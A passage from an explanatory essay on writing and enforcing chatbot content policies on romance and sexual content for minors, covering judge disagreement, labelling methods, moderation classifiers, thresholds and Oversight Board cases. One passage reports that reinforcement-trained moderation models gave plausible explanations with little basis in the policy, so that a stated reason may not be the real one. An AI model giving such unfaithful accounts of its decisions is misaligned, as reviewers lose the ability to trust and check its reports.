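The models also had an easier task because they judged one category at a time, while the people often treated the categories as alternatives and filed a conversation under only one. Models have trouble too when they are given several policies at once. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model matched the golden labels for every policy it received in only 46.3% of tests. A company could ask human labellers about one category at a time and see whether they become more consistent.

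#### The 57-fold fall

For a more realistic test, Berlin and Swanda used WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled 1,200 conversations for each category and had six models label each conversation twice, once using a paragraph-long definition and once using the full policy. Because they had deliberately included many suspicious conversations, they weighted the results to match ordinary traffic.

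The largest improvement in thirty comparisons was for harassing intent. With the paragraph, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed on 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the full policy, they disagreed on 0.4, a reduction of about 57 times. The smallest improvement was for hateful content, where disagreement between Opus and Gemini fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000. Hate speech already has a fairly tight definition, so a paragraph settles most cases.

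Part of the drop in disagreement probably comes from readers flagging less. The full policy excludes fiction without a real target and abuse aimed at the AI, and it limits flags to unambiguous cases. As few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under it. Two readers who rarely flag anything will rarely disagree, so the drop is not evidence that the exclusions are right, though they may well be.

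The long policy also requires a capable model to apply it. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, disagreed with Opus several times as often as the larger models did. In 93% of those disagreements, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not, often because Nano reacted to a harmful word without applying the exclusion that followed. A company that runs a detailed policy on the cheapest model could lose much of the policy's benefit.

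Even the three strongest models had 191 disputes left, counting intent and content separately. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same policy. More than thirty involved role-play about real people. More than fifteen involved a chatbot abusing its user and arose because the policy did not make clear whether the user counted as a target. Both problems would be common under a romance policy, which mostly covers role-play and what a chatbot says to its user.

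Berlin and Swanda did not test a category for sexual or romantic content. They suggest that detailed policies may help more where boundaries are more contested, which would be encouraging for "romantic", but that is a guess. They work at Cisco AI Defense, which has a commercial interest in such moderation tools. They did not release the full policies because the examples could be misused, so outsiders can't judge whether the rulings are sensible.

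### Measuring disagreement with entropy

Counting split decisions treats a lone dissenter the same as an almost even division. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, used entropy, a measure from information theory that distinguishes the two. If $p$ is the share of judges who think a reply complies with a rule, then

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

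Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the judges divide equally. If three of five judges think the reply complies and two do not,

$$H = -0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971$$

A four-to-one split gives about 0.722, nearly three-quarters of the maximum, because the measure rises steeply at first.

He and colleagues took 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for its model Claude and reworded them as instructions. Five open models judged whether the replies in 1,000 WildChat conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule required a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and the models disagreed about it in 94% of conversations. Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, and the rule doesn't specify whether a harmless reply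 about spreadsheets violates it by not mentioning the subject. A content policy can cause the same confusion if it doesn't specify when it applies.

The researchers then told the models how to interpret the rules, using twelve strategies adapted from American legal practice. A "narrow" reader follows the ordinary meaning of the words, a "broad" reader follows the rule's purpose, and an "omitted case" reader refuses to extend a rule to anything it doesn't cover. Giving every model the same strategy usually reduced disagreement in a test on 5,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules. The entropy for the equality rule fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when the models treated anything missing from a list as deliberately left out. But no strategy worked best for every rule, and some increased disagreement. The "omitted case" strategy raised the entropy of a rule about flexibility and human control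 from 0.64 to 0.67.

Lawyers have argued for decades about which of these strategies judges should use, but a company can choose one and put it in the policy. In the romance policy, it could tell readers either to decide doubtful cases by asking whether the chatbot is encouraging attachment or to stick to the listed elements. Without such an instruction, each model uses its own default, which for the five models in this study was usually a broad reading.

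He and colleagues also had a small model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement among judges. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, played all the judges by applying the twelve strategies in turn. In one version, the researchers trained the rewriting model by rewarding it for lower entropy and for staying close to the original text. The rule that a reply must "minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Its average entropy on 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The entropy for a rule against torture and cruelty fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

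### When readers agree on the wrong answer

Users can only know what a policy allows if readers apply it consistently, but it's easy to make a policy consistent by having it test for something other than the intended category. For example, if a policy defined romantic talk as any message containing the word "girlfriend" or "boyfriend", every reader would apply it identically, but it would be useless for telling courtship from advice.

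Something like this happened to the torture rule. The original required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the rewrite only forbids promoting or condoning it. A pasta recipe plainly satisfies the second rule but arguably not the first. The rewrite may be more sensible, but it imposes a different duty. The new rule about threats to humanity has a related problem. Its entropy of 0.033 means that readers nearly always agreed, but they could have agreed either that ordinary replies comply or that they don't.

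He and colleagues asked seven people to check whether each rewrite kept the meaning of the original. They scored it 1 if it mostly did, −1 if the meaning changed significantly, and 0 if they were unsure. The torture rewrite averaged 0.43 and the rewrite on threats to humanity averaged 1. The check also caught some bad rewrites. A simpler method, which asked a model for improved wording without training it, turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every reply include an original "song or rhyme" promoting positive behaviour. It is easy to tell whether a reply meets that requirement, but the annotators gave the rewrite an average of −0.86 for keeping the original meaning.

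The seven annotators compared the wording of the rules rather than the decisions they lead to, so they might not notice when two similar rules classify real conversations differently. The reward for staying close to the original text offers little protection either, because it counts changed characters, and adding "not" to a rule reverses its meaning while changing very few. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewrite will match what the rule's author intended.

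Relying on one model as the judge is another weakness. When five different models applied the equality rule, its entropy was 0.81, the highest of all 56 rules. When Qwen2.5-32B alone applied it under the different strategies, its entropy never exceeded 0.029, making it one of the most stable rules. One model can therefore apply a rule with almost no variation even when five models rarely agree on how to apply it. The entropy of 0.033 for the rewritten rule on threats to humanity came from the same one-model method, so different models might disagree about that rule much more.

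Berlin and Swanda avoid this problem by using models from different companies, though they warn that even those may share biases from training. Models learn from much of the same text, and if "love you" is romantic more often in that text than it is among families, they could all make the same mistake, and their agreement would hide an unresolved boundary case.

The history of the harassment policy shows why an outside check matters. Berlin and Swanda compared its first version with human labels using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect:

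$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The first version of the harassment policy scored 0.47 and missed 65% of what people considered harassment. It explicitly excluded political criticism of public figures, and 17 of the 26 requests it missed were for made-up defamatory claims about named politicians. Models that applied the exclusion faithfully would have agreed with one another, so their agreement would not have revealed the error in the policy. After several narrow edits, the score rose to 0.65, but the policy still missed 48% of what people considered harassment.

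Berlin and Swanda treat the human labels here as the measure of a good policy, but elsewhere in the study they often blame disagreements between people and models on people following their intuition. Both views can be right, since people may misapply a policy while noticing that it has a bad result. But someone has to decide in each case whether the policy or the person was wrong, and they can't tell from greater agreement among models.

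A practical safeguard is to choose test cases and record the right answers before editing the policy. The people responsible for the policy's purpose should choose the cases and approve any edit that changes an answer. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* includes a set of test cases for each policy and advises developers to run them before deploying a change. Those answers reflect OpenAI's view of teenage safety, so a company in Washington would need to add cases that reflect its own reading of the Act.

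### Letting a model draft the policy

Automated drafting could greatly reduce the work of writing detailed policies. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Deep Policy Research, a system that starts with a one-sentence definition and searches the web for more detail. It extracts rules from the pages it finds, removes duplicates, sorts the rest into sections and looks for gaps to research next. After three rounds, it produces a full policy.

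The researchers tested these policies with two small language models on five categories of harmful text. Compared with the one-sentence definitions, the drafted policies raised the average F1 score from 0.752 to 0.792 for one model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for the other. Harassment improved most for the second model, from 0.670 to 0.752. Scores on sexual content barely changed, falling from 0.916 to 0.910 for one model and rising from 0.939 to 0.949 for the other. The one-sentence definition already excluded sex education and defined sexual content by its aim of arousing excitement, which may have been enough for most of the test cases.

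Some of the drafted rules are strange. The system found a student newspaper's report that sex offenders used "I" less and "you" more in their messages than decoys did, and turned it into a rule that messages related to sexual content often have that pattern. The finding may be true of those offenders, but it doesn't define sexual content, and a labeller who relied on it would also suspect recipes and homework instructions.

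Wu and colleagues also compared drafted sections with expert ones in a policy for adverts at Taboola, an advertising company where some of them work. The drafted section on exploitative adverts scored nearly as high as the experts' version (0.908 against 0.920). The one on misleading financial claims scored only 0.597 against 0.833, because the experts' rules depended on the company's own compliance requirements, which are hard to find on the web.

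An expert rule in the test prohibited images of well-known people who had died in the last six months. The closest drafted rule was an observation that exploitative adverts may use a dead celebrity's image for financial gain. A labeller can apply the first rule by checking a date, but the second doesn't settle whether an advert with a photograph of Elvis is acceptable. Someone at the company had to choose the six-month limit, like the 30 days in the romance policy. A drafting system can suggest a number, but it can't find one in the law because Washington's legislators never chose one.

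## From written policy to labels and a classifier

Before a filter can enforce the one-page romance policy, the company needs labelled examples to test the filter and usually to train it. The company also has to decide whether the filter will learn fixed categories in training or take the policy as input each time it classifies a reply.

### Applying a rule or recording an opinion

The company could ask its labellers whether a reply meets the policy's definition of romantic partnership, or whether they personally find it romantic. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls labelling prescriptive annotation when labellers apply a written rule and descriptive annotation when they record their own view.

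When labellers disagree about a rule, either somebody misapplied it or the rule has a gap, and the company can fix both. In a survey of opinion, the disagreement may be the most useful result, and a majority vote discards it. Röttger and colleagues warn against collecting labels without first deciding whether labellers should apply a rule or give their own opinions, because the labels will neither reflect one rule nor measure opinion properly. A company makes this mistake if it gives labellers only the word "romantic" and treats their answers as golden labels.

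The researchers divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave everyone the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third made the same judgment with only a short definition. Agreement averaged 73.9% among those giving personal views, 93.7% among those with guidelines and 72.5% among those with the definition.

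The short definition therefore produced no more agreement than asking for opinions. The experiment covered only one subject, but its result is consistent with Berlin and Swanda's tests of detailed policies. The result should worry companies in Washington, because the Act doesn't define "suggestive dialogue" at all.

Prescriptive annotation suits most legal categories, because a filter has to apply one reading to everybody. Descriptive annotation is useful when the law refers to public opinion. For instance, a survey could help a company estimate what a community finds patently offensive under *Miller*. It would be weaker evidence of what a "reasonable person" would consider sexual under the English definition, since a reasonable person need not agree with the majority. Surveying opinions is also useful before the policy is finished, because replies people disagree about are good candidates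 for boundary rulings.

### Why 98% agreement can be poor

When violations are rare, labellers agree on most items because most items are harmless. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 chatbot replies. They both mark the same 10 as romantic, each marks another 10 that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 970. They agree on 980 replies, or 98%.

Each of them marked 20 replies, so they would have agreed on about 96% even if both had chosen their 20 at random. Cohen's kappa measures how far they improved on chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

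$$p_e = 0.02 \times 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.98 = 0.9608$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.98 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.49$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here, 0.49 is a fairer measure than 98%, because the labellers agreed on only 10 of the 30 replies that at least one of them marked.

Kappa also depends on how common the category is. If the two had agreed on 490 romantic replies and 490 harmless ones, and still disagreed on 20, kappa would have been 0.96. A high kappa on a test set with many violations may therefore not hold for ordinary traffic. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.813 for two researchers who labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. By the final labels, about 30% of those posts broke Bluesky's policy, compared with 2.7% of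 the posts drawn at random.

The gap in the hate speech experiment looks even wider with a version of kappa for larger groups. This kappa was 0.78 with detailed guidelines, 0.20 for personal views and 0.15 with the short definition.

### Who disagrees about sexual images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images, including 300 in a category for sexually explicit imagery. The raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Their overall reliability was 0.24, on a scale similar to kappa.

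An earlier report on the project, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), gives average scores on a scale from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe). Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. The three age groups each averaged 0.96 or 0.97. These averages include violent and prejudiced images as well as sexual ones.

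To see how much this would matter in practice, Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. In each category of image, panels of women were likely to flag between 9 and 14 images that panels of men passed, which means at most 14 of the 300 explicit images. Age made no large difference in the explicit category, though South Asian raters flagged several explicit images that others missed. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that a difference between men's and women's scores stayed nearly the same after 350 sexual and gender-related images were removed, so the difference was probably not specific to sexual content.

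The reliability of 0.24 is not a reason to expect low agreement under a detailed policy, because the researchers deliberately chose images that had divided trained raters and asked for personal views of harm. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) instead gave three raters a five-point scale of sexual explicitness with written descriptions, such as "mildly suggestive content but no explicit nudity" for a score of 2. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.888. That figure is higher partly because half of the prompts were harmless, which made the task easier, and partly because averaging three people's scores raises reliability. A single rater's reliability would be about 0.73, which is still high.

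Differences between countries may matter more than differences within one. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people's views on how harmful sexually explicit language is varied strongly, although people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. They recommend using labellers from varied backgrounds even when everyone applies a written rule, because any rule leaves some decisions to personal judgement.

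### Measuring a labeller's discretion

Labels record what people chose but usually not why, which leaves labelers freedom in how they decide. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) develops a way to measure this freedom and studies labels in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. Companies use such labels to train chatbots.

Suppose a company's principles are to comfort frightened children and to avoid encouraging attachment to the chatbot. A labeller has to choose between the replies "I wish I could hold your hand right now" and "A nurse can tell you how your mum is doing." The first might be more comforting and the second less likely to encourage attachment, so the labeller has to decide which principle matters more. In other pairs, both principles support the same reply, or neither gives a reason to prefer one and the labeller can choose freely.

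Buyl and colleagues took two public datasets in which people chose between pairs of replies, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which reply each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. When they agreed, people chose the reply the principles didn't favour 28.9% of the time in a dataset from Anthropic and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

The researchers call this "arbitrariness", which seems too harsh. They selected the 21 principles themselves, so the labellers had not been working from that list, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. When GPT-4o acted as the labeller, its rate of arbitrariness was below 1%, but only because the test compared its choices with its own reading of the principles.

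The method is still useful for a company whose labellers have a written policy. If they recorded which provision decided each item, the company could see whether someone regularly lets the exclusion for family affection override the ban on professing love. Buyl and colleagues also ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in a conflict. On the Anthropic data, the models they trained to predict people's choices ordered 14% to 21% of pairs of principles differently from people, compared with 35% to 37% for GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model can therefore agree with most human labels and still resolve conflicts between principles differently than people do.

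### Categories fixed in training

The simplest way to get a classifier is to use one that somebody else has trained. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for software developers, describes a free service that scores content in thirteen fixed categories. The sexual category covers "content meant to arouse sexual excitement" and excludes sex education. No category covers romance, so a chatbot message telling a child "I'm your boyfriend now" would probably score low in all of them. Lowering the threshold for sexual content would catch more mild innuendo, but the category still wouldn't cover romance.

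Developers can also misread the service's scores. The category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so an image submitted without text automatically scores 0 in that category. A developer could easily mistake that 0 for a finding that the image is safe.

Bluesky labels much of its sexual imagery automatically with a classifier from the company Hive. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) lists some of Hive's classes. The general class for suggestive images covers shirtless men, underwear, swimwear and "suggestive poses without genitalia". More specific classes include visible cleavage, bikinis and bodysuits that leave the thigh uncovered. Software can detect these features fairly reliably, but a photograph of a school swimming team has several of them. Using them to define suggestive images is the mistake Hart described, of turning the features of a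 typical case into the test for every case. The phrase "suggestive poses" might separate a swimming team from a lingerie advert, but it relies on the word it is supposed to define.

Fixed categories work well when one of them matches the law's category, as might happen with explicit nudity. Otherwise the company has to collect new labels and retrain a model, and repeat the work whenever the policy changes.

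Giving a safety-trained classifier a new policy may not help. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on random Bluesky posts. Its F1, a score combining precision and recall, was 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was built from reached 0.44. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap, perhaps because safety training had tied the model too firmly to one definition of a violation.

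### Models that read the policy

Other classifiers take both the policy and the content as input, so a company can change the filter by editing the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 2024, Chakrabarti and Willner considered general-purpose models too slow and expensive for this job, and they later built a small specialised model called CoPE. It has nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and answers with a single 0 or 1 in under a fifth of a second.

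#### Training on policies that contradict each other

The main risk with a policy-reading model is that it will ignore the policy and rely on its general idea of what is offensive. *CoPE* describes a training method meant to prevent this. For example, one policy might ban every profession of love, while another bans only claims to be the user's partner. "I love you" violates the first policy but not the second. A model that has only learned to recognize romantic talk will get one of these cases wrong, so it has to read the policy to get both right.

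The developers wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including sexual content and harassment, and four stricter or more permissive versions of each. For some subjects they also made small changes, such as removing one protected group from a hate speech policy. This gave them roughly 15 to 25 versions of those policies, each with its own labels for the same content.

The labels had to follow clearly from the policy text, so the developers had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning. An automated tool built on GPT-4 labelled the content under both wordings, and people reviewed the items whose labels differed. The developers revised the policy and repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9.

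The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, on the developers' own tests. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 have fixed categories. A gap means the developers reported no score for that subject.

| | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 80 | 74 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 85 | 60 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 78 | 73 |
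| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 52 | – |

These are good results for a model about a hundredth the size of the leading ones, though GPT-4o is now an old model. The developers held back some content and some policy versions for testing, but those versions came from the same families of policies as the training data. The scores therefore don't show how well CoPE would handle a new subject such as romance. The labels may also favour the automated tool's interpretation, because people mostly checked items on which the tool had given conflicting answers. If it misinterpreted both wordings in the same way, the mistake could easily have gone uncorrected.

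CoPE's developers left out criteria that require outside facts or a guess about the author's intentions. The three elements of the romance policy would suit CoPE, since a reader can look for them in the text. Washington's ban on praise "designed to foster emotional attachment" would be unsuitable because it depends on intent.

#### Learning from a few hundred labels

Going from a few hundred to a few thousand good expert labels usually takes several months, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study by Meta researchers. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate labelled answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries several answers to the same item and the training process rewards the better ones. Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised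 fine-tuning on tens of thousands.

On one task, training on 61 examples gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set of 677. The researchers picked those 61 because the model gave inconsistent answers to them. They left out examples that the model always got wrong, on the theory that these make training unstable. Leaving them out could be risky for a company with an unusual policy, because the rulings furthest from common intuition may be the ones a model always gets wrong at first.

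Rewarding only correct labels shortened the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some training runs produced plausible explanations that had little basis in the policy. The researchers added rewards for longer reasoning and for meeting a checklist of policy steps, which raised F1 on one task from 0.49 to 0.61. Even so, the model's explanation may not be the real reason for its decision, so anyone reviewing a blocked message should check the explanation against the policy.

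#### How much of the policy the model sees

Majumdar and colleagues gave models different amounts of Bluesky's policy. The shortest version, about 240 words, contained only the labels' names and descriptions. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. The exact figures are uncertain because the random sample contained only about 27 violations, and the researchers relied on their own reading of the policy to decide which posts were violations.

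Past decisions worked about as well as the written policy. When the researchers replaced the policy with examples of earlier rulings, Gemini's best score was 0.59, but using the examples cost about three times as much and took about three times as long.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested written rules together with past decisions on two models, Jev and Laya, which take instructions in ordinary language but return only a choice and a probability. In one test, the model had to name which of the 41 parts of Facebook's hate speech policy a sentence violated, or answer that it violated none. Jev was right 29.4% of the time with the written rules alone and 51.6% when it was also given the five most similar past decisions. On Reddit comments, the same addition raised its score from 48.4% to 53.6%.

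Laya benefited much less on the Reddit comments, rising from 35.8% to 37.1%. With only Facebook's written rules, it detected every violating sentence but gave the exact right answer for just 6.2%, because it flagged far too much and usually named the wrong rule. Past decisions are therefore a good supplement if the model can use them, but they also pass on old mistakes. If a company's past decisions include approved compliments like the ones in Meta's chatbot standards, the filter will tend to approve similar compliments even if the new policy prohibits them.

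### Choosing the threshold

The formula for takedown requests also gives a threshold for romantic talk. If $F$ measures how bad a false alarm is and $M$ how bad a missed violation is, the company should block a reply when the probability of a violation exceeds $F/(F+M)$. If missing a romantic message is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold should be 0.2. The company in the hospital case blocked everything above 0.6, which makes sense only if it considered a false alarm one and a half times as bad as a miss. To let the hospital reply through at 0.62, it would have had to consider a false alarm at least 1.63 times as bad. Writing down $F$ and $M$ gives managers specific values to debate, since a threshold of 0.6 alone doesn't show the judgement behind it.

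The number of false alarms then depends on the base rate. The imaginary filter in the first section had 90% recall and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies. In a million chats, of which 1% violate the policy, it would flag 28,800, and only about 31% of those would be real violations. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged chat would need 480 hours to check them all. For 90% precision with the same recall, the filter could raise only 1,000 false alarms, so its false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

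Similarly, on Bluesky, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a precision of 87% on posts the platform had already moderated but only 31% on random posts, with the same policy. Gemini's precision fell from 88% to 55%. The low base rate of violations in the random sample explains much of the drop, but those violations also seem to have been harder to spot, because recall fell too.

#### Why a score is not a degree of violation

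The cost formula works only if scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the replies that score 0.3 violate the policy. Many models' scores are not calibrated. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.8, it was correct on 94% of the Bluesky posts but only 68% of the Reddit comments. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibration.

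The Meta researchers also found that when models reason before answering, their scores cluster near 0 and 1, because the reasoning has already reached a conclusion by the time the model gives its label. Moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore changes very little. Averaging the scores from several separate reasoning attempts spread them out somewhat. In another approach, the researchers had the model give a first answer, review the evidence and answer again. On one task, this raised its recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%.

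Even a perfectly calibrated score measures confidence, not severity. In OpenAI's guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which indicates fairly high confidence that the frame shows violence, not that it is 86% as violent as it could be. "You're my girlfriend now" might score 0.99 as romantic when a chatbot sends it once to a seventeen-year-old. A chatbot that quietly courts a twelve-year-old for months might do far more harm without ever scoring above 0.5. To respond to the worst cases first, a company needs a separate label for severity.

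Calibration is also measured against the company's labels. If labellers would mark 95% of similar replies as romantic, a score of 0.95 is accurate, but a court could still decide that none of those replies breaks the law.

### One message, a conversation or months of history

The company also has to decide how much of a conversation the classifier judges at once, and the wording of the law offers some guidance. Oregon's law refers to statements that simulate romantic interest, which suggests judging individual messages. Washington's phrase "building romantic bonds" describes something that usually takes more than one message.

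A filter that judges single messages can stop a reply before the child sees it. It will catch "I'm your boyfriend" but can't reliably classify "Love you, good night", because that depends on the earlier messages. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can check whether the chatbot has already taken a romantic role.

It would be a mistake to judge a conversation by checking whether the filter flagged any message in it. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of 100 messages is

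$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

If errors were independent, a harmless conversation of 20 messages would have about a 33% chance of containing at least one wrongly flagged message. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true rate would be lower, but a long friendly chat would still look suspicious mainly because of its length. The classifier should therefore judge the conversation as a whole, using labels and a threshold set for whole conversations.

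More context doesn't guarantee much better decisions. In published results that Mazzoni and Failla cite, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% on the Reddit test when it saw only the comment and 57.7% with the most helpful context. Always answering that a comment broke no rules would have scored 50%. Context probably matters more for romance than for Reddit's rules, many of which concern the comment itself.

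Applying the romance policy's pattern ruling requires a month of history. An example prompt from the Meta study shows that a platform can supply the account's name, bio, stated country, number of followers and recent posts. For a chatbot, the most relevant history is what the chatbot wrote, because Washington's Act restricts the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's. A boy's own history could count against him unfairly. If he once asked a chatbot to be his girlfriend, the classifier might wrongly label the chatbot's later help with his homework as romantic.

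Labellers should see as much of a conversation as the classifier will see. Suppose a labeller reads only the two sentences about holding the girl's hand and marks them romantic. If engineers then attach that label to the full conversation for training, the classifier will learn that comforting a frightened girl in a hospital is romantic.

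## Who decides the boundary cases

A classifier makes the first, and usually the only, decision about a disputed item. In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post, although Facebook, Instagram's owner, allowed nipples in posts that raised awareness of breast cancer. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the software did not recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the picture.

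The user appealed to Facebook, which had warned that not every appeal would reach a human reviewer. Facebook's staff noticed the mistake only after the Oversight Board, the outside body that Facebook had set up, chose the case. They restored the post in early December, after the October campaign had ended, and asked the Board to drop the case, arguing that nobody disagreed any longer. The Board refused. It reasoned that a company could otherwise avoid any ruling by reversing its decision at the last moment, and that the user was owed an explanation.

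The table shows what each possible decider could do with a post like this one.

| Decider | Powers | Speed and volume | Reasons | Effect on later cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier** | Removes the post, allows it or refers it to a person | A fraction of a second; every post | The company must explain a removal to users in the EU | Repeats its reading until someone changes the policy, the labels or the model |
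| **Human reviewer** | Applies the policy but cannot add exceptions | Quick; a small share of posts | As above | None, even for the same post |
| **Company's policy team** | Grants exceptions and rewrites the policy | Slower; only cases that someone escalates | As above, though internal guidance may stay secret | An exception can cover one post or many |
| **Oversight Board** | Reverses Meta's decision and recommends changes | 48 hours if urgent, otherwise months; very few cases | Publishes them | Meta considers applying the ruling to identical content in a parallel context |
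| **EU dispute body** | Proposes an outcome that the platform may reject | Normally 90 days; open to most users of larger platforms | Sends its decision to both sides | None |
| **Regulator** | Investigates and fines the company | Months or years; mostly examines whole systems | Usually | Can force changes across a service |
| **Court** | Orders a remedy, awards damages or strikes down a law | Often years; very few cases | Usually, though juries give none | An appeal court's ruling can bind lower courts |

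A language model given the policy might have identified the breast cancer exception, but it would still have applied its own broad or narrow reading wherever the policy was unclear. The decision-makers who can hear arguments and must explain their decisions see almost none of the cases, so most users get whatever reading the classifier or a hurried reviewer applies.

### The Oversight Board on nudity

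The breast cancer case was mostly about enforcement, because the policy already contained the right exception. The Board recommended that Facebook tell users when software had removed their posts, let them appeal to a person, and improve its detection of text in pictures. It also asked the company to check a representative sample of automated removals. Instagram's short rules did not mention the breast cancer exception, so the Board asked Facebook to add it and state which set of rules prevailed.

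The company responded to this and the other early cases in February 2021, when Clegg (2021), in *Facebook’s Response to the Oversight Board’s First Set of Recommendations*, committed to act on 11 of 17 recommendations and to assess five more. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that Instagram improved its text detection that July. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. This is an improvement, although the figure does not show how many of those posts the reviewers allowed.

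The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) describes a case in which human moderators reached different decisions about the same post. A couple in the United States who identify as transgender and non-binary had posted two pictures of themselves to raise money for one partner's chest surgery. Both partners were bare-chested in one picture and one was bare-chested in the other, with tape or hands covering their nipples. Moderators cleared the first post after three users reported it, but another moderator removed it after a fourth report. Moderators left the second post up after two reviews and removed it after a third. Meta restored neither post on appeal.

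A decision to keep a post did not bind the next reviewer, but a decision to remove it ended the matter unless the couple appealed. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly removing a permitted post, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of four reviewers removes it is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

Hostile users can get a permitted post removed just by reporting it often enough. Meta could prevent much of this by treating a human reviewer's decision to keep a post as final unless the policy changes or somebody supplies new information.

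The reviewers had removed both posts for sexual solicitation. Under the public policy, implicit solicitation required both an offer or request for sex and something sexually suggestive. Meta's internal guidance turned these into features that a reviewer could spot quickly. A link to a subscription site could count as the offer, and female breasts covered by hands or objects counted as a suggestive pose. A surgery fundraiser could appear to have both. Meta admitted that this guidance led to wrongful removals, such as when a model tagged a photographer to credit them for a picture.

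The nudity policy, by contrast, was hard to apply because it required reviewers to judge too much. They had to consider at least 18 internal factors about nipples and their exceptions, including a person's sex, gender identity, type of surgery and scars. The same picture could be forbidden if a woman posted it and allowed if the person in it identified as non-binary. The Board called the policy unworkable and asked Meta to adopt clear criteria that did not discriminate by sex or gender. It also asked Meta to bring its internal guidance on solicitation closer to the public rule.

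Meta restored both posts but kept the distinction between male and female nipples. In May 2025, it changed "uncovered female nipples" to "visible female nipples" and added restrictions for users under 18 (Oversight Board, *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women*, 2025).

That decision concerned four posts with pictures for which the public policy had no exception. Meta's policy team sometimes allowed such pictures, but ordinary moderators could not apply these allowances and had no instructions to refer likely candidates to that team, so in practice only well-connected users benefited. Meta removed two posts by ordinary users showing Himba women in Namibia, who traditionally go bare-chested. It kept posts by a Brazilian political party and a German newspaper, whose accounts received extra review. The party had also appealed through a personal contact at Meta.

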